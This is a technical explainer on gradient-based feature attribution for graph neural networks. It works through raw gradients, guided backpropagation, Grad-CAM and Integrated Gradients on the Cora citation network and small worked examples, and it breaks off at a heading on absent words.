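# Gradient-Based Feature Attribution for Graph Neural Networks and Its Limits under Feature Dependence

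## Graph neural networks, node features and attribution

A graph neural network is a neural network for data about linked items, such as atoms joined by bonds, people by friendships, or research papers by citations. Like other neural networks, it is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match known examples. Unlike in other neural networks, a prediction about one item also depends on the items linked to it. Feature attribution takes one of the model's predictions and scores each input by its importance to that prediction. People want these scores to check whether a model relies on something sensible, and sometimes to learn about the subject itself from a model that predicts it well.

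### A citation network as two tables

A graph consists of nodes and links between pairs of nodes, often called edges. Cora, a citation network often used for tests, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citations as links. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora to test the graph convolutional network, which is still among the most popular designs.

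The network receives Cora as two tables. The link matrix $A$ has one row and one column for every paper, with a 1 where a citation connects the row's paper to the column's paper and a 0 elsewhere. Citations have a direction, but Kipf and Welling ignored it, so their matrix is symmetric. Nearly all of its entries are 0 because an average Cora paper has about four links.

The other table, $X$, holds the node features, the numbers attached to each node. In Cora, each paper has 1,433 features, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. A feature is 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 if it does not. The words come from the paper's abstract, according to *N-GCN* (2018), a later paper that used the same data. The features don't record word order or repetition. The table has about 3.9 million cells. Other graphs have different kinds of features, such as the element and charge of an atom, and one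 table can mix categories with measured quantities.

Every Cora paper also has a label, one of seven subjects, and the task is to predict it. Kipf and Welling trained on the labels of only 20 papers per subject, 140 in all, but gave the network the features and links of every paper.

### Message passing

The network's basic operation is message passing, which Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*, break into three steps. For each node, collect the lists of numbers that currently represent its neighbours. Combine them into one list, for instance by adding them. Then put the result through a trained formula, whose output becomes the node's new representation. For the graph convolutional network, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*,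 write one such round as

$$H^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(S\,H^{(\ell)}\,W_\ell\right).$$

Here $H^{(\ell)}$ is the table of node representations after $\ell$ rounds, with one row per node, and $H^{(0)} = X$ is the feature table.

The matrix $S$ combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. In its simplest version, $S = (D+I)^{-1}(A+I)$, where $D$ holds each node's number of links on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix, which adds a link from each node to itself. Multiplying by $S$ replaces each row with the average of that row and its neighbours' rows. If a paper has three links, its own features and those of its three neighbours each get a weight of one quarter, so if the word "neuron" occurs in the paper and in one neighbour, the averaged entry for "neuron" is 0.5.

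$W_\ell$ is a table of trained weights, the same for every node, that turns the averaged list into a new list of weighted sums. A nonlinear function, $\sigma$, then transforms each number in the new list. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, any number of rounds would amount to a single weighted sum.

Kipf and Welling used a slightly different $S$, in which a neighbour with many links counts for less. Graph attention networks compute the entries of $S$ from the nodes' representations, using additional trained weights.

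The first round adds information from direct neighbours to a node's row, and the second adds information from the neighbours' neighbours, because the neighbours' rows already contain it. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two rounds, so its prediction for a Cora paper may depend on words in papers with no direct citation link to it.

The step after the last round depends on the task. In node-level prediction, the network computes a separate output from each node's final row. For a Cora paper, this output is seven scores, one per subject, which the network converts into probabilities. In graph-level prediction, which concerns the graph as a whole, a readout first merges all the rows into one by taking their mean, sum or maximum. Many graph-level tasks come from chemistry, where each molecule is a small graph and the network predicts one property of it, such as how well it dissolves in water.

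### Slopes, gradients and attribution maps

Suppose the network assigns a Cora paper to one of the seven subjects, and someone wants to know which words mattered. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as dividing credit for a single prediction among the inputs, with one number per input. They distinguish it from interpretability, which they use to mean how far a person can predict or check a model's behaviour from its structure alone. They treat explanation as a broader category, since one can also explain a prediction with similar examples or with a change that would have reversed it.

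Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the scores an attribution map when they have the same layout as the input. For a picture, the map is a grid of scores, usually drawn as a heatmap with red for inputs that raise the output and blue for inputs that lower it. For a graph neural network, each paper's prediction has its own map, which is a table of the same size as $X$ with one importance score for each feature of each node.

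Gradient-based methods get their scores from the gradient, which is the list of a formula's slopes, one for each input. The slope for an input is the change in the output divided by the change in that input, when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so one more unit of money adds 1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and 10 if it goes into the second, regardless of how much is already invested.

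In a neural network, the slopes that make up the gradient vary from input to input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justified using the gradient in image recognition by analogy with the linear case. Close to a given image, the network's score for a class is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with the slopes as weights. A small change to a pixel therefore moves the score more when its slope is steeper. The method also takes little computation, since one backward pass yields every slope.

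For a graph neural network with output $f$, the raw gradient consists of the slopes $\partial f/\partial X_{ij}$, one for each feature $j$ of each node $i$. Each cell of Cora's table holds only a 0 or a 1, but the network's formula accepts any number there, so the slope exists. In a model with two rounds of message passing, the gradient has a row of zeros for every paper more than two links away from the one being classified. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that gradient-based methods all measure an input's importance by how sensitive the prediction is to it.

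Gradient-based attribution came to graph models from image recognition around 2019. In March of that year, Xie and Lu (2019) adapted it to citation networks in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*. Two months later, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) tested it on a simulated infection and on the solubility of molecules in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*. They disagreed about what to score. Xie and Lu scored whole papers because they thought single words were a poor unit, given that each paper's feature vector is long and mostly zeros. Baldassarre and Azizpour pointed out that a feature in a graph, unlike a pixel, often means something by itself, so it is worth scoring separately. A full attribution map allows both, since summing a node's row gives a score for the node.

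### What the model uses and what is related to the target

A high score for a word might mean that the model uses the word, so that changing it changes the prediction. It might also mean that the word is related in the data to the target, which is what the model is supposed to predict. For example, papers containing "neuron" may belong to one subject more often than other papers do, whether or not a model has been trained on them.

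*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) gives an example where attributions should be true to the model and another where they should be true to the data. An applicant refused a loan wants to know which features the bank's model responded to, because those are what the applicant would have to change. A biologist looking for genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to drugs wants mainly to learn about the genes rather than the particular model, and many other models might have fitted the data equally well.

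Chen and colleagues studied Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. The interventional version of the method breaks the statistical dependence between features before measuring their effects, while the observational version preserves it. Using health records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of exactly zero. The observational version gave it some of the credit, because it is correlated with features in the model. Neither score is an error, since the model does not use body mass index and the correlation in the data is real.

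Two further tests support the division. In the first, Chen and colleagues reset loan applicants' highest-ranked features to their average values one by one, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the interventional version. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered, and the observational version found more of the 40.

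Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, define the statistical association property for scores meant to reveal relations in the data. A method has this property if it gives a feature $x_j$ non-zero importance only when $x_j$ is statistically associated with the target $y$. Such a method may still give zero importance to a feature that is associated with the target. A feature such as body mass index can be related to the target without the model using it. Conversely, a model can use a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature.

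### Dependence within a node and between linked nodes

Chen and colleagues' two versions give the same scores when the features are independent of one another. The scores differ when there is feature dependence, meaning any statistical relation between features. Two features are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Correlation is linear dependence, the tendency of one quantity to rise or fall in proportion to another. Features can be strongly dependent with little correlation. In a house with both heating and air conditioning, electricity use is high on cold days and on hot ones, so its correlation with temperature may be close to zero even though temperature is a good guide to the bill.

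In a graph, features can depend on each other in two ways. Different features of one node can be related; for example, older people tend to have higher blood pressure. Features of linked nodes can also be related, since friends in a social network tend to be close in age. The first is a relation between columns of the feature table, and the second is a relation between rows. Xie and Lu saw the relation between rows as a basic difference from image recognition, where each input is a separate picture.

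Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or labels. Label homophily is usually measured as the share of links that join two nodes with the same label. A value near 1 means strong homophily, and a value near 0 means heterophily, where links mostly join nodes with different labels. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (2024) measures feature homophily as the cosine similarity of two linked nodes' feature lists, averaged over all links. For two papers described by word lists, the cosine similarity is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of the lists' lengths. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if the lists are identical.

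Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024), in *What Is Missing In Homophily?*, object that such an average mixes two things. Papers on one subject share vocabulary anyway. If citations mostly join papers on the same subject, the average will be high even where the citation itself adds nothing. To isolate what the links add, they model the observed features as the outcome of a spreading process:

$$X = (I - \omega A)^{-1}X(0) = X(0) + \omega A\,X(0) + \omega^2 A^2 X(0) + \dots$$

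$X(0)$ stands for the features that nodes would have if those features depended only on their labels. The next term adds the influence of direct neighbours, the following term adds influence that travels along two links, and so on. The number $\omega$ must be small enough for the sum to converge. A positive $\omega$ makes the features of linked nodes more similar, while at zero the links add no dependence beyond what the labels produce. Because $X(0)$ is unobserved, Zheng and colleagues estimate $\omega$ by reversing the propagation for different values and choosing the value that leaves nodes of the same class most alike.

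$\omega$ can also be negative, in which case linked nodes tend to have different values. Linked nodes can therefore be dependent without being similar. For example, in a trading network where nearly every link joins a buyer to a seller, homophily is close to zero, but the role at one end of a link can be guessed from the role at the other.

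## Computing the gradient of a prediction with respect to node features

The chain rule gives the raw gradient of a graph neural network by multiplying the derivatives along each path from a node feature to the prediction and summing the products over all paths. For a graph convolutional network with two rounds of message passing, the calculation takes a few lines.

The gradient can be taken of either the class scores or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. With seven subjects, a word that only lowered one subject's score would have a positive gradient for the probability of each of the other six. Gradient methods for graphs usually use the scores before softmax too.

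### The gradient of a two-round network

In the notation used so far, the table of class scores is

$$Z = S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W_0)\,W_1,$$

with one row per node and one column per class. The numbers that come out of the ReLU are the hidden units, and each node has its own values for them. Let $x_u$ be the feature list of node $u$, $h_m$ the hidden units of node $m$, and $W_{1c}$ the column of $W_1$ that belongs to class $c$. The score of node $v$ for class $c$ is then

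$$z_{vc} = \sum_m S_{vm}\,h_m W_{1c}, \qquad h_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_u S_{mu}\,x_u W_0\Big).$$

The backward pass works from the score to the features. Since the score is a weighted sum of hidden units, its slope with respect to $h_m$ is $S_{vm}W_{1c}$. The next step back is the ReLU, which has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where its input is negative. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_m$, with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at node $m$ and a 0 for each inactive one, has this effect. (At exactly zero the ReLU has no slope, and the usual convention is to take 0.) Finally, the features of node $u$ enter the hidden units of node $m$ through $S_{mu}W_0$. Multiplying the three parts and adding up over all intermediate nodes gives

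$$\frac{\partial z_{vc}}{\partial x_u} = \sum_m S_{vm}\,S_{mu}\;W_0\,D_m\,W_{1c}.$$

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature of node $u$. Each term of the sum corresponds to a route from $u$ through $m$ to $v$, where $m$ may be $u$ or $v$ itself. The two entries of $S$ give the weight of the route, and the remaining product gives the slope for each feature along it. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of sum for any number of rounds, with longer routes and one mask of active units per round.

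Kipf and Welling divided each paper's feature row by its sum before training, so a paper with 20 words has twenty entries of 1/20. Each slope in the gradient measures the effect of changing one entry while the others stay fixed, but adding a word to the paper would also shrink the other entries. By the chain rule, the slope for a word's original 0-or-1 entry is the slope for its rescaled entry minus the average slope of the words in the paper, all divided by the number of words. Adding a word with a positive slope can therefore lower the score if the words already there have a higher average slope.

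### Walk weights

Without the ReLU, every $D_m$ would be the identity matrix, and the sum over intermediate nodes would reduce to a matrix product:

$$\frac{\partial z_{vc}}{\partial x_u} = (S^2)_{vu}\;W_0 W_{1c}.$$

The first factor, called the walk weight of $u$, is a number that depends only on the links. If $S$ takes plain averages, it is the probability that a two-step random walk from $v$ ends at $u$, where each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours. The second factor is a list of slopes, one per feature, that is the same for every node.

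Take three nodes in a row, a–b–c, with two features each and $W_0W_{1c} = (2, -1)$. Node a averages itself and b, with weight 1/2 each, and node b averages all three nodes, with weight 1/3 each. A two-step walk from a ends at a with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12. It ends at b with the same probability and at c with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The attribution map for a's score is therefore:

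| Node | Walk weight | Slope for feature 1 | Slope for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5/12 | 5/6 | −5/12 |
| b | 5/12 | 5/6 | −5/12 |
| c | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

All three nodes have the same feature ranking, and their gradients differ only by the walk weight. The gradients don't depend on the nodes' actual features, so in a linear network trained on Cora, replacing every word in every paper would not change the map.

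Kipf and Welling's version of $S$ multiplies each walk weight by $\sqrt{d_v/d_u}$, where $d$ is a node's number of links plus one. In the example, this lowers the weight of b from 0.42 to 0.34 because b has more links than a. The other two weights stay the same.

### What the ReLU changes

To put the ReLU back into the example, suppose the network has two hidden units. The first is the sum of the two averaged features. The second is twice averaged feature 2, minus averaged feature 1. The class score is the first unit minus the second. Without the ReLU, the score's slopes with respect to averaged features 1 and 2 are again 2 and −1.

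Now let a have only feature 1, b neither feature, and c only feature 2. At node a the averages are 1/2 and 0, so the second unit's input is −1/2 and the ReLU switches it off. At node b both averages are 1/3 and both units are active. Routes through a now carry the slopes (1, 1), from the first unit alone, while routes through b still carry (2, −1). For the features of a, and equally for those of b, the total is

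$$\tfrac14\,(1, 1) + \tfrac16\,(2, -1) = \left(\tfrac{7}{12},\ \tfrac{1}{12}\right).$$

Node c is connected to a only through b, so its slopes are still (1/3, −1/6). Feature 2 now slightly raises the score at a and b and lowers it at c. The nodes' features affect the map only by determining which hidden units are active. Changes in which units are active are also one source of noise in attribution maps.

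Xu and colleagues proved that the walk weights still hold on average if every route through the network's units is active with the same probability. Each node's expected share of influence is then its random-walk probability, where one node's influence on another is the sum of the absolute slopes of all the numbers in the final representation. They also drew heatmaps for networks trained on Cora with two, four and six rounds. These looked much like the heatmaps of random walks, but the comparison was only by eye. The equal-probability assumption is also strong. In the three-node example, the node features, rather than chance, turn the second unit off at a and on at b.

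The link with random walks explains why gradient maps from the same network can differ so much in spread. In a densely linked part of a graph, a walk can reach almost any node within a few steps, so a deeper network's gradient spreads thinly over many nodes. In a more tree-like part, the walk stays near its starting node, so the gradient is concentrated around that node.

Other designs need changes to the formula. In a graph attention network, the entries of $S$ depend on the features, which adds terms for how the weights change with the features. Some networks combine neighbours by taking the maximum. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that the backward pass then goes to only one of the inputs, so if a person has several sick neighbours, the gradient may credit only one.

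### Neighbours with a slope of zero

The added link from each node to itself affects which nodes' features enter a prediction. Without it, every two-step walk from a goes to b and then either on to c or back to a, so b's features never enter a's score. The gradient of a's score with respect to b's features is therefore correctly zero, even though deleting b would cut a off from the rest of the graph.

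Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, saw the effect of this in citation networks. For each paper in Cora, they deleted every neighbour with a non-zero gradient score. In a graph convolutional network without self-links, 61% of the papers kept their predicted subject. When they deleted all neighbours, only 17% did. They advise against using gradients to rank neighbours in networks without self-links.

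To see a node's importance as a go-between, one can treat the links as inputs too, giving each a weight and taking the prediction's slope with respect to that weight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) uses these edge gradients to account for the results of GNNExplainer. This popular method looks for the links a prediction needs by adjusting a weight between 0 and 1 on each. The paper proves, for a simplified two-class setting, that if a link's slope has the same sign over that whole range, GNNExplainer's objective favours a weight of 1 when the slope is positive and 0 when it is negative. In the paper's tests, signs rarely changed in node-level tasks but almost always did in graph-level ones.

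### From a feature table to one score per node

People often want a single number for each node instead of a full map. There are several ways to get one. They disagree even on the three-node example with the ReLU, where a and b have slopes of (0.58, 0.08) and c has (0.33, −0.17):

| Score for a node | a and b | c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the slopes | 0.33 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
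| Largest absolute value | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Squared norm (sum of squares) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| Norm of the positive part | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.8 |

The plain mean keeps the direction of the overall effect, but positive and negative slopes cancel, so a node with two strong, opposite slopes can score zero. Absolute values prevent this but lose the direction, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look alike.

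Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient over the three colour channels of a pixel. Taking the largest over 1,433 word features would make a paper's score depend on a single word. Llorente and colleagues chose the mean absolute value for graphs, so that every feature contributes to the score. They rejected the squared norm because squaring gives extra weight to features with large gradients.

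The squared norm is the score in sensitivity analysis, one of the methods that Baldassarre and Azizpour brought to graphs. The method runs an ordinary backward pass, then squares the gradient's entries and adds them. In their simulated infection, a sick person infects everyone they are physically linked to, except immune people, and the network predicts who is sick one step later. When a healthy person caught the disease from a neighbour, sensitivity analysis gave a high score to the person's own node. This correctly describes the slope, since someone who was sicker at the start would come out sicker at the end. But the person started healthy, and most people would name the neighbour as the cause.

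Taking the positive part of the gradient means replacing negative slopes with zero. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, scored atoms by the norm of the positive part, to keep only what contributes to the class. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, did the same for the slopes of links and divided by the largest, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Llorente and colleagues object that a steep negative slope indicates importance as much as a steep positive one does. In the example, taking the positive part hides that feature 2 of node c lowers the score.

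None of these reductions accounts for whether a feature is present. A Cora paper's features are mostly zeros, so nearly all the slopes in its row belong to words it lacks. A high score for a paper may mostly reflect the effect of adding words to it.

### Guided backpropagation

Instead of reducing the finished map, one can change the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharper pictures of what activates a unit in an image network. Their method, guided backpropagation, differs from the ordinary gradient only at the ReLU. Let $p$ be the input to a hidden unit in the forward pass, and $r$ the slope that arrives at the unit from the output side. The ordinary gradient passes $r$ on if $p$ is positive. An earlier method called Deconvnet ignores $p$ and passes $r$ on if $r$ is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

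$$r \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbf{1}[p>0]\;\mathbf{1}[r>0]\;r.$$

The aim is to leave out units that lower the output. A two-round graph network has only one layer of ReLUs, and $r$ has the sign of the unit's weight in $W_{1c}$. Guided backpropagation therefore ignores every hidden unit with a negative weight for the class. Deconvnet does this too, but it also ignores whether each unit is active, so its map for such a network does not depend on the node features.

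In the three-node example, the second unit has a negative weight, so only the first contributes. The slopes become (5/12, 5/12) for a and b and (1/6, 1/6) for c. Feature 2 of node c now has a positive score, although increasing it would lower the class score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the result "an imputed version" of a gradient.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found a more serious problem in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In a trained image network, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture whichever class they asked about, while the ordinary gradient changed greatly. They also proved that in a network with random weights and enough filters (hidden units), guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. A clear picture from guided backpropagation may therefore show little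 beyond the input itself.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to a graph like Cora, because the number of filters needed grows with the number of inputs per filter. For image filters with 27 inputs, about a thousand filters are enough for a good reproduction, but a hidden unit in a Cora network has 1,433 inputs, and such networks are usually small. The sign error at node c requires only a hidden unit with a negative weight.

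Guided backpropagation has had modest effects on graphs. In the infection example, it correctly identified the sick neighbour but gave very little importance to the link between the two people. Llorente and colleagues compared it with the ordinary gradient, Deconvnet and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They deleted neighbours in order of score and tracked how many papers kept their predicted class. On Cora, with a graph convolutional network that had self-links, the area under the resulting curve was 0.80 for the ordinary gradient and SmoothGrad, and 0.79 for guided backpropagation and Deconvnet. They suggest that differences between the methods build up with depth and that graph networks are too shallow to show them. This fits the formula, since a two-round network applies the modified rule only once. They also scored each neighbour by the mean absolute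 value, which hides changes of sign.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for image networks, whose last layers tend to respond to whole parts of objects and still keep track of where they are. Pope and colleagues adapted it to molecules. Let $H_{nk}$ be the $k$-th number in the representation of node $n$ after the last round, $N$ the number of nodes, and $y_c$ the score of the whole graph for class $c$. Grad-CAM first averages the slopes over the nodes, which gives one weight for each position $k$ in the representation, and then uses these weights to score each node:

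$$\alpha_k = \frac1N\sum_{n}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial H_{nk}}, \qquad L_n = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k H_{nk}\Big).$$

Unlike the raw gradient, the Grad-CAM score uses the values of the representation as well as the slopes. In Pope and colleagues' network, the readout averages the representation over all atoms, and a weighted sum of these averages gives the class score. The slopes are therefore the same at every atom, and before the final ReLU the atoms' scores add up to the class score, apart from any constant term. For this design, Grad-CAM matches an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), up to a constant factor. CAM works only for networks with such a readout, while Grad-CAM can be used wherever the slopes can be computed.

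The map loses detail because it has only one score per atom and none for the atom's individual features. After three rounds of message passing, an atom's representation also contains information from atoms up to three bonds away, so a high score may be due to one of them.

The final ReLU discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative regions in a picture probably belong to other objects, and their method located objects less accurately without it. This reason is weaker for molecules. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024), a study of whether molecules are biologically active, dropped the ReLU because the label applies to the molecule as a whole. It added up the scores from the first, third and seventh layers, rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1, and kept those above 0.7. Negative scores in one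 layer could therefore offset positive ones in another, but the cut-off still removed the atoms that counted most against activity.

Pope and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, the positive part of the gradient and other methods on three sets of molecules, one of them labelled by whether the molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The atoms highlighted by Grad-CAM differed most between the two classes. Those highlighted by the positive gradient differed little, so it is a poor guide to why a molecule belongs to one class rather than the other. The positive gradient had the highest fidelity, measured as the loss of accuracy after hiding every atom with a score above 0.01. But both methods highlighted many atoms, and hiding more atoms tends to lower accuracy further whichever atoms they are, so the fidelity result is hard to interpret.

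All of these tests concerned whole graphs, and Grad-CAM's formula is poorly suited to node-level prediction. If the class score of one Cora paper is a weighted sum of the entries in its final representation, the gradient of that score with respect to every other paper's final representation is zero. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all nodes and applies the resulting weights to every paper. Each paper then gets an attribution proportional to its own class score, or zero if that score is negative, even if no chain of citations connects it to the paper being explained.

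## Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

For a Cora paper, the raw gradient gives every word in the vocabulary a slope, even words the paper doesn't contain. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so absent words score zero. Integrated Gradients also uses the feature's value, but averages the slope over a range of inputs. Both methods estimate how much a feature contributed to the output, while the raw gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in the feature.

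The gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, the gradients are 1.05 and 10. If someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000. The second investment returns more per dollar, but most of the final capital comes from the first.

For a node-feature table, gradient times input is

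$$G_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}.$$

In the three-node example with the ReLU, node a has only feature 1, node c has only feature 2 and node b has neither, so only two scores are non-zero. Feature 1 of a scores 7/12 and feature 2 of c scores −1/6. These add up to 5/12, which is a's class score. Node b scores zero, although part of a's class score passes through it.

### Saturation

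The scores add up in this way because the example network has no biases, which are constants that many networks add to the input of each hidden unit. With biases, a feature's slope can be zero even though the output depends on the feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then saturates, meaning it stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though removing the feature would lower the output from 1 to 0.

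In a graph, several neighbours can saturate a unit together. Suppose $x$ is the number of a paper's neighbours that contain the word "neuron", and $x = 2$. The output's slope with respect to the word is zero for both neighbours. Deleting the word from one neighbour doesn't change the output either, because the other neighbour keeps it at 1.

Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. For $f$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. In the example with two neighbours, each one's word gets 1/2.

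*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) found the same pattern in a large image network. The output for the correct class rose quickly near the baseline and barely changed over the rest of the line.

### Completeness and computation

With a baseline table $X'$ of the same size as $X$, the Integrated Gradients score for feature $j$ of node $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (X_{ij}-X'_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}\big(X'+\alpha(X-X')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

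where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The links stay fixed.

The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they sum to the change in output from the baseline:

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = f(X)-f(X').$$

This follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by its $X_{ij}-X'_{ij}$. Integrating this rate from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ gives the total change in the output.

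The sum of the scores depends on the output at the baseline, which need not be zero. Suppose $f$ is the probability of one of Cora's seven subjects. In a network without biases, a feature table of zeros gives every subject a probability of 1/7. If the prediction is 0.9, the scores sum to $0.9 - 1/7$, or about 0.76.

Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times input for the class scores of a graph convolutional network without biases. Multiplying the whole feature table by $\alpha$ multiplies the input of every hidden unit by $\alpha$, so no unit switches on or off and the gradient stays the same along the line from the baseline to the input. The two methods differ if the network has biases or if $f$ is a probability.

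In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}\approx (X_{ij}-X'_{ij})\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}\Big(X'+\tfrac{k}{m}(X-X')\Big).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more points if they do not. In the saturation example, 20 points give 0.9 and 100 give 0.98, while the correct value is 1. The check covers only the total, so errors in individual scores can cancel and go unnoticed. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so 100 points take about as much computation as 100 raw gradients.

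### Which nodes to scale

In image recognition, it is natural to scale the whole picture up from the baseline. In a citation network, the prediction for one paper depends on the words of many papers, so one can scale all of their feature rows together or only one row. These two choices can give different attributions even in a very small network.

In the three-node example, scaling all the rows together gives feature 2 of node c a score of −1/6. Scaling only c's row from zero to its actual value, while a keeps feature 1 throughout, gives a score of 0. On the first half of this path, a's feature 1 keeps the second hidden unit at b off, and c's feature 2 raises a's class score with a slope of 1/6. On the second half, the unit is on and the slope is −1/6, so the two halves cancel.

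Both scores for c are correct. Deleting feature 2 from c leaves a's class score at 5/12 if the other nodes stay unchanged. The −1/6 is c's share of the change in that class score when the whole graph goes from empty to full. But scores from scaling one row at a time don't divide up a single total. Here they are 7/12 for a and 0 for c, which add up to more than 5/12.

Work on molecules usually scales all the input features together. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, scales all node and edge features together from zero, on the grounds that its networks detect no pattern in an all-zero input. Sundararajan and colleagues did the same with a network that predicted whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Because of completeness, they could add up the scores by group. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and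 all other pairs contributed −3%.

A related network gave several atoms in a molecule identical scores although they had different neighbours. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to discover a design flaw in the network, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### What zero stands for

A word feature of zero means that the paper does not contain the word, so a table of zeros describes a citation network whose papers contain none of the words.

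If the network divides each paper's row by its sum, as Kipf and Welling's did, the scaling has to come after the division. Scaling the row before the division has no effect, because $\alpha$ cancels out. The network then receives the same input everywhere on the line except at the baseline, and the scores for the paper's words add up to zero.

For categories such as chemical elements, a row of zeros describes an atom of no element, which may never occur in training. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) instead used a "null graph", which keeps the molecule's links but sets every atom and bond to an extra "unspecified" category. To make the output for such graphs neutral, they made null graphs from 20% of the positive training examples and labelled them positive or negative at random.

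The zero point of a continuous measurement may be arbitrary. If a network's output rises by 1 per degree Celsius, gradient times input gives a score of 20 at 20 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 and the slope is 5/9, so the score is about 38. The network behaves identically in both cases, and the scores differ only because the two scales place zero at different temperatures.

Zero can also be an extreme value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a zero baseline, a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get a score of 0, although that level would be fatal. Standardising a feature, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes zero its average value. But then a patient of average age gets a score of 0 for age, however strongly the model relies on it.

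Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an ordinary picture can also bring a class's output near zero. Ancona and colleagues consider a zero baseline reasonable but arbitrary. They also note that any baseline value is ambiguous, because a real input can have the same value.

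Averaging the scores over many baselines, such as feature lists drawn from the data, reduces the dependence on any single baseline, but it requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, compared a zero baseline with random ones on four sets of artificial graphs. The zero baseline did worst when they set the features of the highest-scoring nodes to zero. With that baseline, the model's average confidence rose on all four sets.

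### Absent words

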